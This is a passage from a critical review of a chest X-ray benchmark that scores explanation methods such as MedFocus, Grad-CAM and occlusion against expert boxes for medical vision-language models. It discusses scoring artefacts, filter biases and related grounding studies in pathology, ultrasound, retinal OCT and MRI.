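$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde x_c, q, y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.90. Covering the heart lowers it to 0.81, covering the left lung to 0.45, and covering both lungs to 0.30. The values of $\Delta_c$ are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.10, so MedFocus returns a box around each lung. If $e^{-\Delta_c}$ is at least 0.75 for every region and pair of regions, MedFocus treats no region as driving the answer and returns the whole image.

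### The scores

Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the experts' boxes, and recall is the share of the boxes that the method marks. The table shows results for one-word answers, averaged over the six models.

| Method | ImaGenome: IoU (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | VinDr-CXR: IoU (%) | PadChest-GR: IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
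| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Model names the region, MedSAM outlines it | 37.6 | 46.6 | 74.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 44.4 | 65.4 | 7.4 | 18.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 50.4 | 24.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Raw attention, selected head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
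| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Model writes box coordinates | 8.2 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| LRP | 5.7 | 22.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that no existing method reliably finds the evidence behind these answers. However, they tested some competing methods in a weaker form than they could have, such as RISE with only 64 random masks per image.

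Many methods did worse when the models reasoned step by step. On ImaGenome, the IoU of Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.5% to 23.7%, while that of MedFocus fell only from 54.3% to 53.0%. MedFocus dropped more on VinDr-CXR, where its average fell from 14.9% to 10.4%. The scores for the two types of answer are only roughly comparable, because the filters kept different questions for each. A map for a step-by-step answer also has to explain the probability of the whole text, including words that don't depend on the X-ray.

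MedFocus handles long answers poorly because its formula counts drops in log-probability and ignores rises. Suppose covering a region lowers the log-probability of 50 words by 0.02 each and raises that of 50 others by the same amount. The whole answer is as probable as before, yet $\Delta_c$ is 1.0 and $e^{-\Delta_c}$ is 0.37, below the cut-off of 0.75. Xiong and colleagues report that MedFocus fell back on the whole image much less often for step-by-step answers. They suggest that reasoning makes models use anatomical evidence more consistently, but longer answers alone could produce the same result.

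### Marking almost everything

Gradient-weighted attention came second on ImaGenome with a recall of 99.9%. A program that marks the whole X-ray always has a recall of 100%, and its IoU and precision both equal the share of the image that the experts' boxes cover. Gradient-weighted attention's scores fit this pattern on all three collections, so it may have marked nearly everything. If so, the boxes cover about 39% of the average image in ImaGenome, 23% in PadChest-GR and 8% in VinDr-CXR. No other existing method beat its IoU on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR.

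The fault may lie in how the benchmark turns maps into boxes. The software keeps the top tenth of a map's non-zero pixels, groups neighbouring ones and draws a rectangle around each group. A diagonal band 10 pixels wide, running from corner to corner of a 224-by-224-pixel image, covers only about 6% of the image, but the rectangle around it covers all of it. A compact map can produce a box that is too small. If its top tenth forms a neat block inside a marked box that covers 39% of the image, the IoU is only 10/39, or 26%. MedFocus skips this step because it produces boxes directly.

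To check whether the fixed cut-off was unfair, Xiong and colleagues tuned it for three methods, separately for each model, on 144 other questions:

| IoU, average over all samples (%) | Fixed cut-off | Tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, selected head | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| Occlusion | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| MedFocus | 37.9 | no cut-off needed |

After tuning, the three methods still score well below MedFocus. Gradient-weighted attention, which marks nearly the whole image, also averages about 26% on the same samples. Tuning therefore raised three quite different methods to a score that can be reached without a heatmap, by marking nearly everything.

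Precision is a better guide to whether a method picks out the right area, because it penalises a small map less. A map placed at random on ImaGenome should have a precision of about 39%. Rollout is far below that, at 12.7%, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are slightly above it. Occlusion reaches 60.3%, close to MedFocus's 64.7%. It is more precise than MedFocus on the other two collections, with 22.1% against 16.0% on VinDr-CXR and 44.0% against 41.1% on PadChest-GR. The same pattern appeared on a seventh model, Lingshu-7B. Occlusion seems to find the right area about as well as MedFocus but marks less of it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the filters show that the box as a whole matters, and the model may need only part of it.

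MedFocus also has an advantage on ImaGenome, because ImaGenome's boxes follow anatomical regions and MedFocus takes its list of 11 regions from the same source. Of the 804 ImaGenome samples with one-word answers, 767 involve the lungs. MedFocus chose the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%, so it must often have chosen both together. Covering both lungs hides everything that covering one does, so MedFocus will tend to choose the pair even if one lung holds nearly all the evidence. A program that always drew boxes around both lungs, without using the model, might also score well, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. On VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, MedFocus's lead over occlusion shrinks to 1.2 points of IoU.

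Xiong and colleagues checked that the region MedFocus chose matters to the model. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the chosen region covered, compared with 0.57 when a region of the same size elsewhere was blacked out. The gap is large, but some of it arises because MedFocus chose the region with the biggest effect.

### The answers that survive the filters

The benchmark covers a small minority of the models' answers. Of all the questions put to Qwen2.5-VL-7B for a one-word answer, 2.3% passed the three filters, compared with 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from it. Most of Qwen's excluded answers were wrong, since it missed 75.3% of the findings, but only about 9% of its correct answers passed the edit-based filters. MedGemma-4B had the highest share, at 17%. The two MedGemma models supply 55% of the one-word samples, so the averages in the main table lean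 towards their results.

Xiong and colleagues label the other correct answers "ungrounded", which is too harsh for some of them. The evidence may appear twice, or the software may have failed to remove it. Doctors recognise an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the chest's, so a model that does this properly could change its answer when the background changes. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may exclude such cases.

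Some cases may also have passed the filter by chance. Suppose a model reacts to edits at random, and each of the three edits has a one in three chance of changing its answer. The chance that the answer changes after the box edit and stays the same after both background edits is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 15%. Across the six models, between 6% and 17% of correct answers passed, and only MedGemma-4B exceeded 15%. Chance can't explain everything, because 34% of MedGemma-4B's correct answers on ImaGenome passed. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many answers showed the reverse pattern, changing after a background edit and staying the same after the box edit, which would help.

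The filters also favour large findings, probably because a bigger edit is more likely to change the answer. Questions whose boxes covered more than two anatomical regions rose from 27.8% of the ImaGenome questions before filtering to 44.7% afterwards, which gives an advantage to a method that marks whole lungs.

### Other kinds of medical image

Little comparable work exists outside chest radiology. Researchers have tested whether VLMs use the evidence in other medical images, whether their attention matches expert boxes, and whether heatmaps of ordinary classifiers are faithful, but mostly in separate studies.

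Xiong and colleagues chose chest X-rays because they knew of no other kind of medical image with both expert boxes and software for editing a single region. Half a year later, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used a general inpainting program to erase lesions from colonoscopy, breast ultrasound, MRI, CT and chest X-ray images. As a control, they inpainted an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. This control matches the lesion edit more closely than editing the entire background does, because the two edits differ mainly in whether the lesion disappears.

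Nine commercial VLMs answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the original images with lesions. After the lesions were erased, the models still reported them on 41% to 62% of the images. Some lesions may have remained partly visible, since specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they assessed. But even on the 20 accepted images, the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time. The study tests the models' answers but not heatmaps, although its images would suit a test of both.

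Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, after which it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions. But on unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model they had started from. Good behaviour on edited images may therefore not carry over to real ones.

*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention maps of ten VLMs with expert boxes on 500 tissue images. On the larger of two test sets, the best model had a recall of 71.6% but a precision of only 29.4%. On a related dataset, attention was nearly uniform, as if more than 90% of the patches had shared it equally. For most models, the map also changed little when the question was about a different structure. Training on pathology didn't reliably help. Patho-R1-7B answered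 more questions correctly than the general model it came from, but its maps' overlap with the boxes was 4.7 IoU points lower. The study shows that attention maps locate structures poorly in pathology, but because it didn't cover or edit the marked regions, it doesn't show which tissue the answers depended on.

Ultrasound has even less evidence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging*, reviewed 32 studies and found no common protocol for checking whether the image supports what a model writes. They warn against relying on attention maps alone and recommend tests that mask a region or remove a view. *EchoVLM* (2025) judges Grad-CAM maps by eye and concludes that the model relies on relevant features, although the maps also mark image edges and black areas. *Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation* (2025)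 measures how often abnormal scans receive more attention than normal ones. Training raised this rate from 39.1% to 80.7%, but a model could reach 100% without attending to the abnormality itself.

*A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fecso, Morano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 general-purpose VLMs could draw boxes around 13 kinds of finding in retinal scans. The best reached an F1 score of 23.7%, although models judged whether a finding was present with up to 73% accuracy, weighting present and absent cases equally. Like the pointing in the *AnswerMap* tests, this measures whether a model can locate something on request, not whether a heatmap explains its answer.

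In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested the faithfulness of heatmaps on breast MRI, but their model was an image-only transformer. They compared seven heatmap methods using deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, and varied how they removed the patches.

| Deletion score | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches painted extremely dark | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
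| Patches given the scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Patches hidden from the attention layers | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When the removed regions were filled with the extreme black, which was darker than anything in the scans, good maps looked hardly better than random ones. The other two removal methods clearly separated good maps from random ones. The choice of removal method also matters for MedFocus and the occlusion maps it is compared with, because both depend on black masks. In Xiong and colleagues' own comparison, MedFocus had an IoU of 37.9% with black boxes and 32.3% when RadEdit filled the same boxes with healthy-looking tissue.
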